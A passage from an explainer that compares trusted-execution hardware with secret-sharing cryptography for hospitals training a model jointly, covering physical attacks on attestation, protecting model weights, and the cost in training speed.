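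Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices on the memory bus as a goal, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". An attack that hobbyists can carry out for under $1,000 does not sound sophisticated. However, Nvidia leaves encrypting the CPU's memory to Intel and AMD.

The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The bank mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and can rely on the provider to guard the building. The hospitals, however, distrust the company that holds the machine, and it could open the machine without anyone noticing. It could also leave that machine alone, buy another server, extract a key from it and use the key to forge reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15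 minutes.

Weights are at the same risk when a developer installs a model at a customer's site, because the customer has physical access to the machine. A hospital that trained on its own protected computer could also attack that computer to get weights the group had agreed to hide.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from machines in verified secure locations, or only from particular processors known to be in such locations. The hospitals could rent a machine from a cloud provider with no interest in their data and record the identity of its processor before they begin. This would stop an attacker from using a key stolen from another machine, but the hospitals would have to trust the provider's guards and staff.

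### Compared with cryptography

Training inside protected hardware is much faster than training on secret shares. Protected hardware added 11 to 24% to the training time of large models on eight GPUs, while the method in *VeilTune* was about 500 times slower than ordinary training. Protected hardware can also run ordinary training programs with few changes.

With secret shares, the company could take its server apart and learn nothing about the scans, as long as it did not collude with the university running the other server. Protected hardware requires the hospitals to trust the chip makers, the firmware and the people who have access to the machine, and one successful attack could expose every scan and all the weights.

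The hospitals could reduce that risk by training on their own computers and sending only masked updates to the protected machine. If the company broke into that machine, it would get the sum of the updates and the joint weights, but not any single hospital's update. However, each hospital would again hold a copy of the weights.
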